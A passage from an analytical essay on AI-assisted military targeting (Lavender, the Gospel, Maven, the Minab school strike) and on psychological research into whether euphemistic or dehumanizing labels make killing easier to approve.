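The Israeli army denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. But both outlets reported a 2023 lecture in which an officer from the army's signals intelligence unit described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known members of a group. This is hard to reconcile with the first part of the denial. The lecture supports the existence of a ranking tool,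 but the claims about 20-second reviews and the error rate still rest on the unnamed officers. Their accounts agree with one another, but the same journalist collected them.

The Gospel is better documented, because the army advertised it. The army wrote on its website in November 2023 that the system produces recommendations for an analyst, and that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. This may only be a clumsy way of saying that the army wants accurate software, but it could also make an analyst who disagrees look like a fault in the process. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Unnamed sources in +972's earlier investigation of the Gospel said that target files gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill.

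None of this shows the exact words on either screen, and English reports could not fully convey them. The ordinary Hebrew term for a targeted killing is *sikul memukad*, literally "focused foiling", which is milder than its usual English translation. A test of how wording affects Israeli officers would have to use the Hebrew.

### The moral-buffer argument

The idea that a screen can weaken a person's sense of responsibility is older than any of these systems. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, set it out in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004) and *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). She uses "moral buffer" to mean the distance that an interface or machine puts between a person and their sense of responsibility for an act.

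Cummings begins her argument with physical distance. People find it harder to hurt someone they can see and touch, and she cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks. With the victim in another room, 65 percent of volunteers went to the highest voltage. The share fell to 40 percent with the victim in the same room, and to 30 percent when the volunteer had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate.

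The next step is abstraction, in which a weapons interface replaces the victim with symbols. The operator works with icons and menus and doesn't have to picture a body. One of Cummings's examples is a strike-planning program that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She thought the dog strengthened the moral buffer.

When software has picked the target and matched a weapon to it, the operator who clicks may feel that the computer made the decision. The operator then expects to feel less guilt, because responsibility seems to lie partly with the machine, even though a machine cannot bear any. This is close to Bandura's displacement of responsibility, with software in place of a superior officer.

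Cummings's papers argue from older research and examples, and don't include an experiment comparing a group using a buffered weapons interface with a group using a plain one. The step about shared agency is also weaker than it looks, because people can talk about a computer as if it decides things and still blame the person who used it. In 1995 Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 computer science students. They found that 83 percent attributed some decision-making or intention to computers, but only 21 percent consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

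Greater distance also doesn't always mean greater abstraction. The British pilot who told Lee about watching one man for weeks was thousands of miles away, but he saw far more of that man than a colonel ten miles from the target would learn from a two-line card.

Only the abstraction step has much to do with vocabulary. An interface could show "kill two civilians" in red capitals and still weaken the operator's sense of responsibility, because a machine generated the nomination. Evidence for moral buffers in general therefore wouldn't show that the word "neutralize" strengthens them. An experiment would have to change the wording while keeping the screen and the apparent source of the nomination the same.

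One of Abraham's sources came close to describing a moral buffer. He and everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he said of Lavender that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But he also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. It may have been easier because he felt less responsible or because he thought the choices were fairer, and only the first would be a moral buffer. He did not mention the wording in either remark.

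### What a machine adds to old vocabulary

Armies used standard forms and abbreviations long before AI. A mild verb on a screen is therefore not new, but software changes the setting in which people read it.

A machine-generated nomination built from a template prints "suspected operative" for weak and strong cases alike, unless the designers add a field for doubt. A staff officer with a weak case might instead write "we think this is him, mostly from one phone call", and the commander would see from the awkward wording that the evidence was thin.

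The more names a machine nominates, the less time an officer has to review each one. At 20 seconds each, an officer would get through fifty names in under 17 minutes, and if one in ten was wrong, about five of them would be mistakes. It isn't clear whether hurry strengthens or weakens the effect of a euphemism. A rushed reader has less time to recognize that "neutralize" means "kill", but may also skip the verb and look only at the name and the score.

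Most readers of nominations will not have seen a score before. An "82" beside a man's name labels him as probably an enemy, with a degree attached, but doesn't soften the fact of killing him. The label's meaning depends on a threshold that the approver may never see. Suppose, with invented figures, that software marks 1,000 people who score 90 or more, and 50 of them are not fighters. Commanders want more targets, so someone lowers the threshold to 80, which adds another 1,000 people, including 300 who are not fighters. The list now contains 350 mistakes in 2,000, or 17.5 percent instead of 5. Each card still reads "suspected operative", although the label has become much less reliable. According to Abraham's sources, the army did move Lavender's threshold, and lower settings brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

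Showing the score would at least let an approver see that 82 is lower than 95. But the approver could easily read 82 as an 82 percent probability, and a score has that meaning only if someone has checked it against known cases.

Lastly, a machine-generated card has no single author whom the approver can question. A commander can ask an analyst how she knows something, and can blame her later if she was careless. A ranking is the work of many people, including engineers, the officer who set the threshold and the clerk who entered the coordinates, and none of them is present when it is approved. Under Bandura's theory, this should make it easier for approvers to displace responsibility. The effect could also be the opposite, because software can log who clicked and when, which might make approvers feel more exposed, and experiments have found that people sometimes distrust advice because it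 comes from a machine.

So if approvals rose after an army introduced such a system, the verb would be only one of several possible causes, and probably not the main one.

### The dispute over systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute a common defense of military AI, that machines would fight more humanely because they don't feel rage, fear or a wish for revenge. They point out that many of the worst atrocities were orderly. The killers worked through lists and procedures, and their calm didn't make them kinder but did make them more effective at killing.

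Renic and Schwarz draw two claims about autonomous weapons from that history. They argue that a system that selects people by their data has to treat each one as an instance of a pattern, and that this lowers the moral standing of those it targets. They also argue that the people who do the killing end up processing a queue and gradually lose the habit of judging for themselves whether a particular person should die. They later applied the argument to Israel's use of the Gospel.

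The claim about victims is partly a moral objection that no experiment could refute. Someone may hold that killing a man for matching a profile wrongs him even if the profile is right and the approver agonizes over the decision. The claim about killers is a prediction that evidence from users could support or weaken. If the sources are accurate, the 20-second reviews fit this prediction, but a shortage of time would also produce short reviews in people whose moral judgement was intact.

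Turning people into data is also not always degrading. Doctors use transplant waiting lists to treat patients more fairly than they would by impression. A list's contents and its readers' aims matter more than its format. Systematic killing does not need AI either, since the staff who produced the Haymaker slides tabulated jackpots and EKIA without it.

The case for structured displays is that conversation can change or leave out important information. In February 2010 an American drone crew in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, watched three vehicles full of civilians. Analysts in Florida reported seeing children. The crew argued with them over the radio and by text, "children" turned into "adolescents", and the ground commander approved a strike that killed at least 15 people. A display with a fixed field for children, which the analysts filled in and the crew couldn't edit, would have shown the commander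 the original report. A fixed field also makes it visible when information is missing, whereas in conversation nobody may notice that the question of civilians never came up.

That is a good argument for including the field, but the number in it has to be accurate. Abraham's sources said that, for strikes on junior suspects, the army estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number of pre-war residents and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five people, even if all ten had stayed. A commander would have seen a precise figure based on little evidence. Even an accurate figure doesn't guarantee restraint. If the sources on the Gospel are right, officers often knew how many civilians a strike would kill and approved it.

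Renic and Schwarz seem right that a queue of scored names could weaken judgement, and their critics seem right that talk is a poor safeguard. Better data on the screen would help prevent mistakes about who is in the house, but it would do less to restrain a commander who knows who is there and approves the strike anyway.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. According to The Intercept (2026), an American official called the strike a "targeting error" in which the military mistook the school for part of the base.

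Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168, and the local prosecutor later lowered it to 156, a figure that includes a fetus. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives Airwars' range as 157 to 168. The disagreement is small for a strike that left many bodies unrecognizable.

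The exact nomination isn't public. Invented versions show why it matters whether the fault lay in the wording or in the label:

| | True status label | False status label |
|---|---|---|
| Literal wording | Destroy the school and kill about 150 people, mostly children. | Destroy the navy building and kill the sailors inside. |
| Sanitized wording | Neutralize school. Probable collateral damage: about 150 people, mostly children. | Neutralize navy facility. Probable collateral damage: none. |

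Almost any officer would refuse both cards in the middle column, even the sanitized one that says "neutralize". Many would approve both cards on the right. Rewriting the lower right card in plain English produces the card above it, which contains the same error, and approving it would have killed the same children. The only correction that helps is changing "navy" to "school", which requires information about the building.

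An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years earlier, but that the finding never spread widely enough to reach the people who developed the target. Satellite images show a fence between the school and the base by 2016. A visual investigation in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had been easy to find online. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old intelligence was a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

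A CNN investigation in July 2026, summarized in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, added that someone could have caught the error at approval. Three unnamed sources told CNN that the targeting databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some of the affected strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". The analyst's note about the school was in a separate tool. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that staff had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unchecked.

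The warnings apparently concerned the age of the records, not the children. "This record needs review" is accurate but bland, and a commander in a hurry could dismiss it without picturing anyone. "Nobody has checked in ten years whether this is still a military building" would have been harder to ignore. This is a guess about wording, but it is more promising than any guess about "neutralize", because such a warning would have sent someone to check the building.

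The role of AI is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators found three contributing causes. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* lists them as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the over-reliance was that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. The company has since built tools that look for such inconsistencies.

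Nobody in these accounts claims that AI invented the target. They describe people taking the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that someone had checked. This seems to conflict with CNN's report that warnings existed and commanders overrode them. The accounts could both be true if the warnings were in the older databases while staff were watching Maven, or if different people made the two mistakes. The Pentagon hasn't published its report, which might settle the question, and in October officials were planning to hold it until after the midterm elections. For now, the evidence for the false label is strong, the claim that commanders overrode warnings rests on three unnamed sources, and the account of AI's role rests on leaks from the inquiry.

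Moral disengagement could still have contributed. Commanders who approved hundreds of targets in a day may have felt less about each one, which may have made warnings easier to skip. None of the published accounts contains evidence of what they felt. A stale record, a note in the wrong tool and a rush to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours explain the attack without moral disengagement.

### Strikes in Somalia

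If machine-generated nominations make strikes easier to approve, civilian harm might rise where an army introduces them. In November 2026, Shabibi, in partnership with The Intercept, published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased afterwards, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a fair challenge to the claim that AI makes targeting more humane.

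Comparing the years before and after Maven shows little about why the harm rose. The number of strikes that used the software is classified, so the comparison has to include strikes in which it played no part. The rules had also changed a few months earlier. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that in 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders could then attack anyone they considered a member of the militant group Al Shabab, even if the person did not threaten the United States, as the rules had previously required. Fewer agencies also had to vet each strike. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes and that the required certainty about civilian casualties fell. The pace of strikes rose too, with 47 in 2018 and 28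 in roughly the first three months of 2019, according to SpaceWar.

Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even if the wording on the screen had stayed the same. A study that separated Maven's effect from that of the new rules would still measure the whole system, including faster searches, more detections and a different display. To isolate the effect of the wording, some approvers would have to see "kill" and others "neutralize" on otherwise identical nominations, and nothing in the public record suggests that this happened in Somalia.

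## Does a milder word change how a killing is judged?

Psychologists have made the comparison missing from the Somalia case by giving some people a mild word for an act and others a harsh one. The milder word usually makes the act look somewhat better. But most participants were members of the public rating strangers' conduct, and most of the acts were offenses such as bribery and lying. Very little of this research concerns killing, and no published experiment seems to have compared "neutralize" with "kill" in otherwise identical target nominations.

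### The aggression experiment of 1975

Bandura's evidence that sanitized labels increase aggression comes from Diener and colleagues (1975), *Effects of Altered Responsibility, Cognitive Set, and Modeling on Physical Aggression and Deindividuation*. The study measured participants' own aggression, so in that respect it resembles approving a strike more closely than a questionnaire about somebody else's behaviour does.

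As the title indicates, the label was only one of several influences the experiment studied. It was part of the "cognitive set", the frame of mind in which participants approached the task. The experiment also studied participants' responsibility for their actions and the example other people set.

In a 1999 article, Bandura summarized the result by saying that people behave more cruelly when an assault has a sanitized name than when it is called "aggression". Elsewhere he specifies that the sanitized name was that of a sport. This detail matters for targeting because sports have rules and the players have agreed to take part. A person who thinks an assault is a game has some reason to believe that the victim consents and that nobody will be badly hurt, so the label changes the apparent facts as well as the tone.

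The experiment is decent evidence that people hit harder when they think they are playing. It is weak evidence about technical synonyms for killing, because playing a game implies consent, whereas "neutralize" doesn't suggest that the commander consented to the bombing.

### Agreeable and disagreeable words

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) varied wording more directly, in four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements that described someone's action with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. In one statement, Emily worked at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse". Another pair was "enhanced interrogation" and "torture".

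In the first two studies, participants said how much they agreed with an action and whether the statement describing it was true, deceptive or a lie. They viewed the actions more favourably when the term was agreeable, but they considered both kinds of description largely truthful. In the third study, participants judged people who used either kind of term to be considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars, but this comparison doesn't show that people trust a euphemism as much as plain speech.

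In the fourth study, the choice of term had less influence, though still some, on the opinions of participants who also received factual details of the event. Walker (2023) concludes that loaded words are more persuasive when details are scarce, based on eight experiments with 4,828 participants in the dissertation *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*. The published summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size.

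The fourth study is the most useful for judging the claim about targeting. The invented nomination gives the weapon, the building, the hour and the expected number of civilian dead, so one verb should matter less there than in a single line about Emily. The finding about truthfulness is less reassuring, because readers can discount a statement they think is a lie, but an officer who reads "neutralize" probably won't feel misled or ask for a plainer version.

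The difference between agreeable and disagreeable terms may also overstate the effect of a euphemism, because the harsh term could account for much of that difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate an act 6 out of 10 under a mild name, 5 under a plain one and 3 under a harsh one. The mild name raises the rating by 3 points compared with the harsh name, but by only 1 compared with the plain name. Replacing "kill" with "neutralize" is more like the second comparison, because "kill" is plain rather than harsh.

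Some pairs of terms also differ in meaning, as "civilian" and "enemy" do when they describe the dead. "Activist" and "extremist" are another such pair. Walker told Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, that he became interested in the subject after noticing that some people used the first word and others the second for the same protesters.

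Kara-Yakoubian illustrates the research with "killing" and "neutralizing". The reported results are for agreeable and disagreeable terms in general, so they don't give a separate effect for "neutralizing", even if participants saw that pair. Walker acknowledges that the people and events were fictional and that participants knew nothing about the speaker. A commander, by contrast, usually knows which staff wrote the brief and what they mean by their jargon.

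Familiar terms could also make people trust the speaker more. In Walker's later experiments, Democrats and Republicans rated speakers who used their own side's terms as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the same events neutrally. If officers respond to military jargon in the same way, they may approve a brief more readily because its author sounds like a competent colleague.

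### Bribery, fraud and company conduct

Stanley and Neck (2024), in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, found similar effects when they studied reactions to bribery and fraud, with 3,081 participants in total. Euphemisms made the wrongdoing seem less serious and reduced the punishment that people wanted. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) report in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* that the influence persisted even when participants later read an accurate description. An analyst who reads a mild label before the evidence might therefore keep some of the first impression.

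*Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool* gave some participants euphemistic versions and others plain versions of six scenarios about companies' social responsibility. Euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable, but they also improved people's opinion of ethical ones. Moral disengagement alone does not easily explain the second result, because a good deed brings no self-condemnation to suppress. At least part of the effect probably comes from something else, such as the professional sound of the wording.

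Some mild phrases don't work as euphemisms. *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* reaches this conclusion about a phrase common in both everyday speech and scholarly writing. A broad review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concludes that the way language frames an issue has powerful but not inevitable effects, since people can redescribe the issue to themselves. An officer might do this by reading "neutralize" and thinking "kill."

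### The size of the effect in one small experiment

Gorodnicheva and colleagues measured how much a softer word changes the perceived severity of a violation. Thirty-eight people read 40 short scenarios in three versions each. One version used a direct word for a rule violation, one used a softer word, and one used a word that made the conduct harmless. Participants rated each version from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe violation).

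| Version | Average severity |
|---|---|
| Direct word | 4.09 |
| Softer word | 3.61 |
| Harmless conduct | 0.74 |

The softer word lowered the rating by 0.48 points, about a tenth of the scale. This reduction was about one seventh of the 3.35-point gap between the direct version and harmless conduct. Participants still thought something seriously wrong had happened.

The effect of tone alone may be smaller. One of the word pairs was "lie" and "conceal", and a blood donor who conceals his HIV status from a doctor may only have refused to answer, not claimed to be healthy. A difference of about 0.43 points remained after Gorodnicheva and colleagues adjusted for the words' length, frequency and emotional qualities, so differences in meaning could explain much of the result. Each participant also read all the versions, which made the contrast easier to notice. In a pretest, fifty other people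 rated the direct versions 2.14 and the softer ones 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 3, a gap of only 6.5 percent of its range.

The team also recorded electrical activity at the scalp. Direct words produced a larger response than softer ones 500 to 700 milliseconds after they appeared. The responses did not reliably differ in the 300 to 500 millisecond window, when a word that doesn't fit its sentence normally produces a response. Gorodnicheva and colleagues infer that euphemisms affect how readers evaluate an act rather than how they first recognize the word.

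That is plausible, but the late response is not a simple measure of condemnation. Words for harmless conduct also produced a larger late response than the euphemisms did. Gorodnicheva and colleagues suggest that harmless endings stood out because most scenarios contained a violation.

The experiment found no evidence that the softer words had less effect on people who enjoy demanding thought, though with only 38 participants it could easily have missed a modest difference.

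Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011), in *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, measured electrical changes in people's skin as they read aloud swear words, euphemisms for them and neutral words. The swear words produced the largest response. They argue that people learn to associate the sound of an offensive word with an emotion, so another word for the same idea doesn't trigger it. By the same reasoning, an officer might react more calmly to the word "neutralize" than to "kill" but still expect to feel just as guilty about the death.

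### Words about killing and civilian deaths

Studies closer to war tend to change more than the tone of the wording. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a validation study of moral dilemmas, cites earlier research in which people were more inclined to do nothing when a dilemma used "kill" and more inclined to act when it emphasized "save". "Kill" draws attention to the victim, while "save" draws attention to the survivors. The line about protecting civilians on the Tripoli teaching card works like "save", drawing attention to the people being protected.

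*Human or not* deals with sanitized language for foreign civilians killed in war. It argues that political leaders can influence public attitudes with such language, such as "surgical pressure" for "air strikes" or "bombings". A member of the public who hears "surgical pressure" may not realize that anyone is dropping bombs. An officer whose card lists a 500-pound bomb knows this, so a strong effect on the public could reflect a misunderstanding that officers don't share.

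"Collateral damage" could also change what readers believe about intent. Inkstick's *Do civilian deaths reduce support for the Pentagon* describes a dissertation by Roblin with six survey experiments, two of them on nationally representative samples. Support for using force was highest when civilian deaths were described as accidental, lower when they were described as foreseeable, and lowest when they were described as intentional. The deaths on the invented card are foreseeable, because the planners expect them. If "collateral damage" makes a reader think of an accident, it will raise support by making the strike seem less deliberate than it is. "The bomb will probably kill two civilians" would correct that mistake, and if support then fell, it would be because readers were better informed.

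### The unidentified bystander

Status labels can change judgments far more. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don’t know can hurt you*, tested this in five experiments with 2,204 participants. Study 1a recruited 464 American adults online in 2016. They read about a US pilot in Iraq who could fire a missile at a farmhouse containing an Islamic State fighter known for making chemical weapons. The missile would also kill a second person, whose description varied between seven groups of participants. These are the results for five of the groups:

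| Second person in the farmhouse | Said the pilot should fire |
|---|---|
| Another Islamic State soldier | 77.9% |
| Unidentified | 58.5% |
| Muslim extremist who agrees with Islamic State | 53.7% |
| Farmer who profits from the war | 31.8% |
| Innocent civilian farmer | 24.2% |

(The paper later gives 48.1 percent for the extremist.) Across all seven groups, the bystander's identity had an effect size of 0.47 (Cohen's *w*). Researchers conventionally call 0.5 large.

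Every group was asked whether the pilot should fire "to kill both people inside", so a milder verb can't explain the results. The groups were given different information about who would die. A person with an active conscience can reasonably give different answers about a soldier and a farmer, because the choice is different.

The result for the unidentified person is troubling because participants had no evidence that he was an enemy, yet 58.5 percent endorsed the strike, more than twice the share who did when he was an innocent farmer. One possible explanation is that each participant imagined either a soldier or an innocent farmer, then answered like the people who had read that description. The experiment didn't measure what participants imagined, but about 64 percent would have had to imagine a soldier to produce this result (24.2 + 0.64 × 53.7 = 58.6).

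Participants also rated how much the second person deserved to die, from 1 to 7. The soldier averaged 4.49 and the unidentified person 3.1. Participants still rated the unidentified person higher than the known non-combatants, including the extremist and the farmer who profited from the war, so leaving out a person's status apparently counted against him.

Study 1b repeated the experiment in 2020 with 271 Americans and found a similar pattern, as did another study that used a fictional war. British participants endorsed the bombing less often than Americans. Danielson and colleagues attribute this to weaker belief in total war, the view that enemy civilians are legitimate targets.

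Deleting the "enemy" label from records like Haymaker's therefore isn't enough, because many readers may still assume that the person killed was an enemy. The wording "Status unknown, no evidence that he is a fighter" might work better, though Study 1a did not test it.

### Surveys of support for war

Surveys on moral disengagement are closer to Bandura's theory but provide less evidence about the effect of wording. In the best known, McAlister, Bandura and Owen (2006) interviewed a random national sample of Americans by telephone. The attacks of 11 September 2001 happened partway through the survey, and moral disengagement scores were higher afterwards. People with higher scores were more supportive of immediate strikes on suspected terrorist sanctuaries and of bombing Iraq.

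McAlister and colleagues reported that disengagement "completely mediated" the effect of the attacks on support for force, meaning that the attacks had no remaining effect once the statistical model included people's disengagement scores. This is consistent with the attacks causing disengagement, which then caused support. But people who already wanted retaliation could have adopted the justifications afterwards, and anger or fear could have raised both disengagement and support. The attacks also gave people new reasons to think force was necessary, and people can respond to such reasons without setting aside their moral standards.

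Reichert treats the findings as a correlation. The timing of the attacks doesn't establish causation, because the attacks changed people's fears, anger and beliefs at the same time. An experiment would have to change disengagement without also changing these.

The survey also can't separate euphemism from the other mechanisms of moral disengagement. McAlister and colleagues list justification of lethal means, disavowal of responsibility, minimizing of civilian casualties, attribution of blame and dehumanization, but not euphemistic labelling. Even if disengagement did cause support for war, the survey's result would not show that saying "neutralize" causes disengagement.

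Reichert mentions one randomized experiment, in which persuasive messages changed attitudes towards force in the short term. This is better evidence of causation, but a persuasive message can contain arguments, blame and comparisons, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a single label.

### From judging to approving

Nearly all these participants judged what somebody else had done or should do, so they had no guilt of their own to avoid. Someone who approves a killing does have guilt to avoid, which could make a euphemism more tempting. But an approver also has more reason to read carefully and may have to defend the decision later. Experiments in which people judge the conduct of strangers can't show which influence is stronger.

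Words can affect people's own choices when little is at stake. In *The power of moral words* (2019), participants chose whether to take 50 cents or leave it for another person. The payoffs stayed the same while the names of the choices changed, and loaded names such as "steal" influenced what people chose. But participants gave up at most 50 cents by avoiding "steal". The stakes are much higher for an officer whose refusal to strike may leave a rocket team free to fire.

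Professional experience may weaken the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 people who had no legal training. Half of the participants read gruesome descriptions of harm, and half read plain descriptions of the same injuries or deaths. Gruesome language made the harmful acts seem morally worse to the untrained group but made no significant difference to the judges or attorneys. The difference between the groups was modest (η² = 0.07, or about 7 percent of the variation in moral ratings).

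Judges, like commanders, work with standard forms and unpleasant facts, so this result is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect a smaller effect on trained staff. Only about half of the 45 judges read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The judges had worked in criminal law for an average of 19 years and may have differed from the untrained group in education or temperament as well as experience. They were also judging other people's acts rather than their own, and the experiment replaced plain words with gruesome ones, not mild ones.

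Professional training doesn't protect against every irrelevant influence. Baez and colleagues cite research in which random numbers affected judges' and prosecutors' sentencing decisions. By analogy, a commander who isn't swayed by the word "neutralize" might still give too much weight to a number such as 82 beside a man's name.

Baez and colleagues also asked how much punishment each person deserved. They report that intention and profession affected those ratings, but they report no such effect for gruesome language. So even when wording changes how bad an act seems, it may not change how much punishment people think is deserved.

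Danielson and colleagues came a little closer to measuring how uncomfortable people feel about approving a strike. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who opposed the imaginary bombing were more comfortable with their answer (5.38) than those who endorsed it (4.63). The bystander's identity made no reliable difference to comfort, although it greatly changed how many people endorsed the strike. Since participants chose their own answers, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody has shown that a milder verb would make people more comfortable endorsing a strike.

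A lower severity rating does not necessarily lead to more approvals. Suppose an officer rates how wrong each proposed strike would be from 0 to 5, and refuses anything rated 4 or higher. If sanitized wording lowered every rating by 0.48, as in the experiment by Gorodnicheva and colleagues, it would change the decision only for strikes otherwise rated between 4 and 4.48. The wording would add 3 approvals per 100 proposed strikes if 3 fell in that range, and none if all 100 were clearly acceptable or clearly outrageous.

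## Does describing people as less than human make killing them easier?

A few writers say drone crews called the people they killed "bugsplat". The word likens them to insects, whereas "neutralize" only avoids mentioning the killing. Studies of euphemism can't explain a word that degrades the victim, so the relevant evidence comes from research on dehumanization.

"Bugsplat" is also an odd example of dehumanization. Propaganda that calls people vermin presents them as a threat, whereas a bug on a windscreen is too small to matter. Crews who used the word for a body on their video feed must have done so after the strike, so it couldn't have affected that strike's approval. It could still have made them feel less guilty or made the next strike easier.

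### The overheard insult

*The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing* (Webber, 2014), a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, describes the founding experiment, which Bandura, Underwood and Fromson ran in 1975. Volunteers believed they were helping to test whether punishing people with electric shocks improved their decisions. Before the test began, the researchers left a microphone on, supposedly by accident, and the volunteers overheard them discussing the people who were about to receive the shocks. Some volunteers heard that these people were perceptive and understanding, others heard that they were "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and a third group heard nothing about their character.

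Volunteers who had heard the insult punished more harshly. The difference was especially large when a group shared responsibility for the punishment and, in a second study, when the shocks did not improve anyone's decisions.

The result for shared responsibility matters for targeting because analysts, lawyers and commanders each handle part of a strike. The result for shocks that didn't work is harder to interpret. Volunteers might have turned up the shocks out of contempt, or because they thought an "animalistic" group needed stronger ones to learn.

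The experiment measured behaviour, which makes it more useful than a survey of opinions. But the insult both compared people to animals and accused them of bad character. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, point out that the experimenters did not account for dislike, which the insult presumably increased too. Volunteers might have been just as harsh towards a "rotten bunch" with no mention of animals.

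The insult also came from the people in charge, so a volunteer could have taken it as a hint that nobody would object to severe shocks. A colonel who calls the enemy "animals" in front of his staff may give the same hint, which could affect even officers who don't believe the enemy are less than human.

### Woodlice with names and numbers

Webber wanted to measure the act of killing, so he used woodlice. He told students they would play the part of exterminators and showed them a converted coffee grinder with a chute, next to small cups that each held a live woodlouse. The students tipped the woodlice down the chute, pressed a button and heard grinding. The chute was blocked, so no woodlice died, and the noise came from pieces of Styrofoam.

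Insects have no humanity to take away, so in three of his four studies Webber made some of them seem more human instead. In Studies 1 and 3, he labeled the cups with either names, such as Ethan, Madison and Speckles, or numbers. In Study 2, he described woodlice as having personalities, emotions and lifelong partners, and showed a picture of the cartoon woodlice from *A Bug's Life*. Study 4 compared a dehumanizing description with a neutral one.

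| Study | Comparison | Killing | Guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names or the numbers 1 to 10 | 50% volunteered with names, 72.5% with numbers | No reliable difference |
| 2 | Human-like or scientific description | Average of 1 killed with the human-like description, 2 with the scientific one | No reliable difference |
| 3 | Names or codes such as 1A0042 | Fewer killed with names | More with names |
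| 4 | Dehumanizing or neutral description | Not compared | Less with the dehumanizing description |

The 78 students in Study 1 could earn the same course credit by reading an essay instead of killing anything. Names reduced the share volunteering to kill from 94 to 76 percent among men and from 57 to 29 percent among women. Webber describes the overall effect as a 72 percent reduction in the probability of killing, but 72 percent is the reduction in the odds, after adjusting for sex. The share of students who volunteered fell by just under a third.

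The other evidence on killing is weaker. Studies 2 and 3 were small, with 35 and 40 students. In Study 2, the difference of one woodlouse was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.054), even after Webber adjusted for how similar each student thought insects and humans were. Study 1 found no effect on guilt, but this is less of a problem for the theory because only the students who volunteered to kill answered the guilt questions. Those with qualms had probably chosen to read the essay instead.

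Webber attributes these effects to moral justification, another of Bandura's eight mechanisms. Students rated their agreement with statements such as "Sometimes, exterminating insects is the right thing to do" on a scale from 1 to 7. In Study 1, their ratings averaged 4.50 when the woodlice had numbers and 3.84 when the woodlice had names. Once Webber's statistical model included these ratings, the labels no longer had a reliable effect on volunteering. He concludes that seeing a victim as less human makes killing easier by making it easier to justify.

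This may be right, but the students answered the justification questions after deciding, and in many cases after apparently grinding up ten animals, so some may have come up with their reasons afterward. Adding justification to the model also reduced the estimated effect of the labels by only about a quarter (from −1.19 to −0.89), which leaves much of the effect unexplained. With the 74 students in this analysis, that reduction was enough to make the remaining effect statistically unreliable.

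It is also unclear whether the labels changed how human the woodlice seemed. In Study 1, students gave similar answers about this whether they saw names or numbers. Webber suggests that the names influenced students unconsciously. Alternatively, students may have been reluctant to kill an animal that the laboratory staff seemed fond of, since half the names were pet names such as Speckles.

### How far insects can stand in for people

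Webber does not equate killing an insect with killing a person, but he defends the method because it measures a choice to kill, while most research on dehumanization measures attitudes, which often predict behaviour poorly. The students thought the insects would die, and some refused to kill them.

The killing had a trivial purpose, though, which was to find out what being an exterminator feels like. An officer who approves a strike usually thinks it will protect someone, and the officer's card already supplies a justification, such as the rockets that the commander's team will fire. If describing people as less than human works by making killing easier to justify, as Webber thinks, it may add little when the officer already has a strong justification.

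Naming a woodlouse also gives it something it normally lacks, whereas replacing a person's name with a number takes something away. Webber calls the numbered group "dehumanized", but Studies 1 and 3 had no group with unlabelled cups, so they show that names protected woodlice compared with numbers. They cannot show that numbers put woodlice in more danger than no label.

I would therefore put little weight on the size of these effects.

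 Their direction is more informative, since it matches what Bandura found with people and shocks.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

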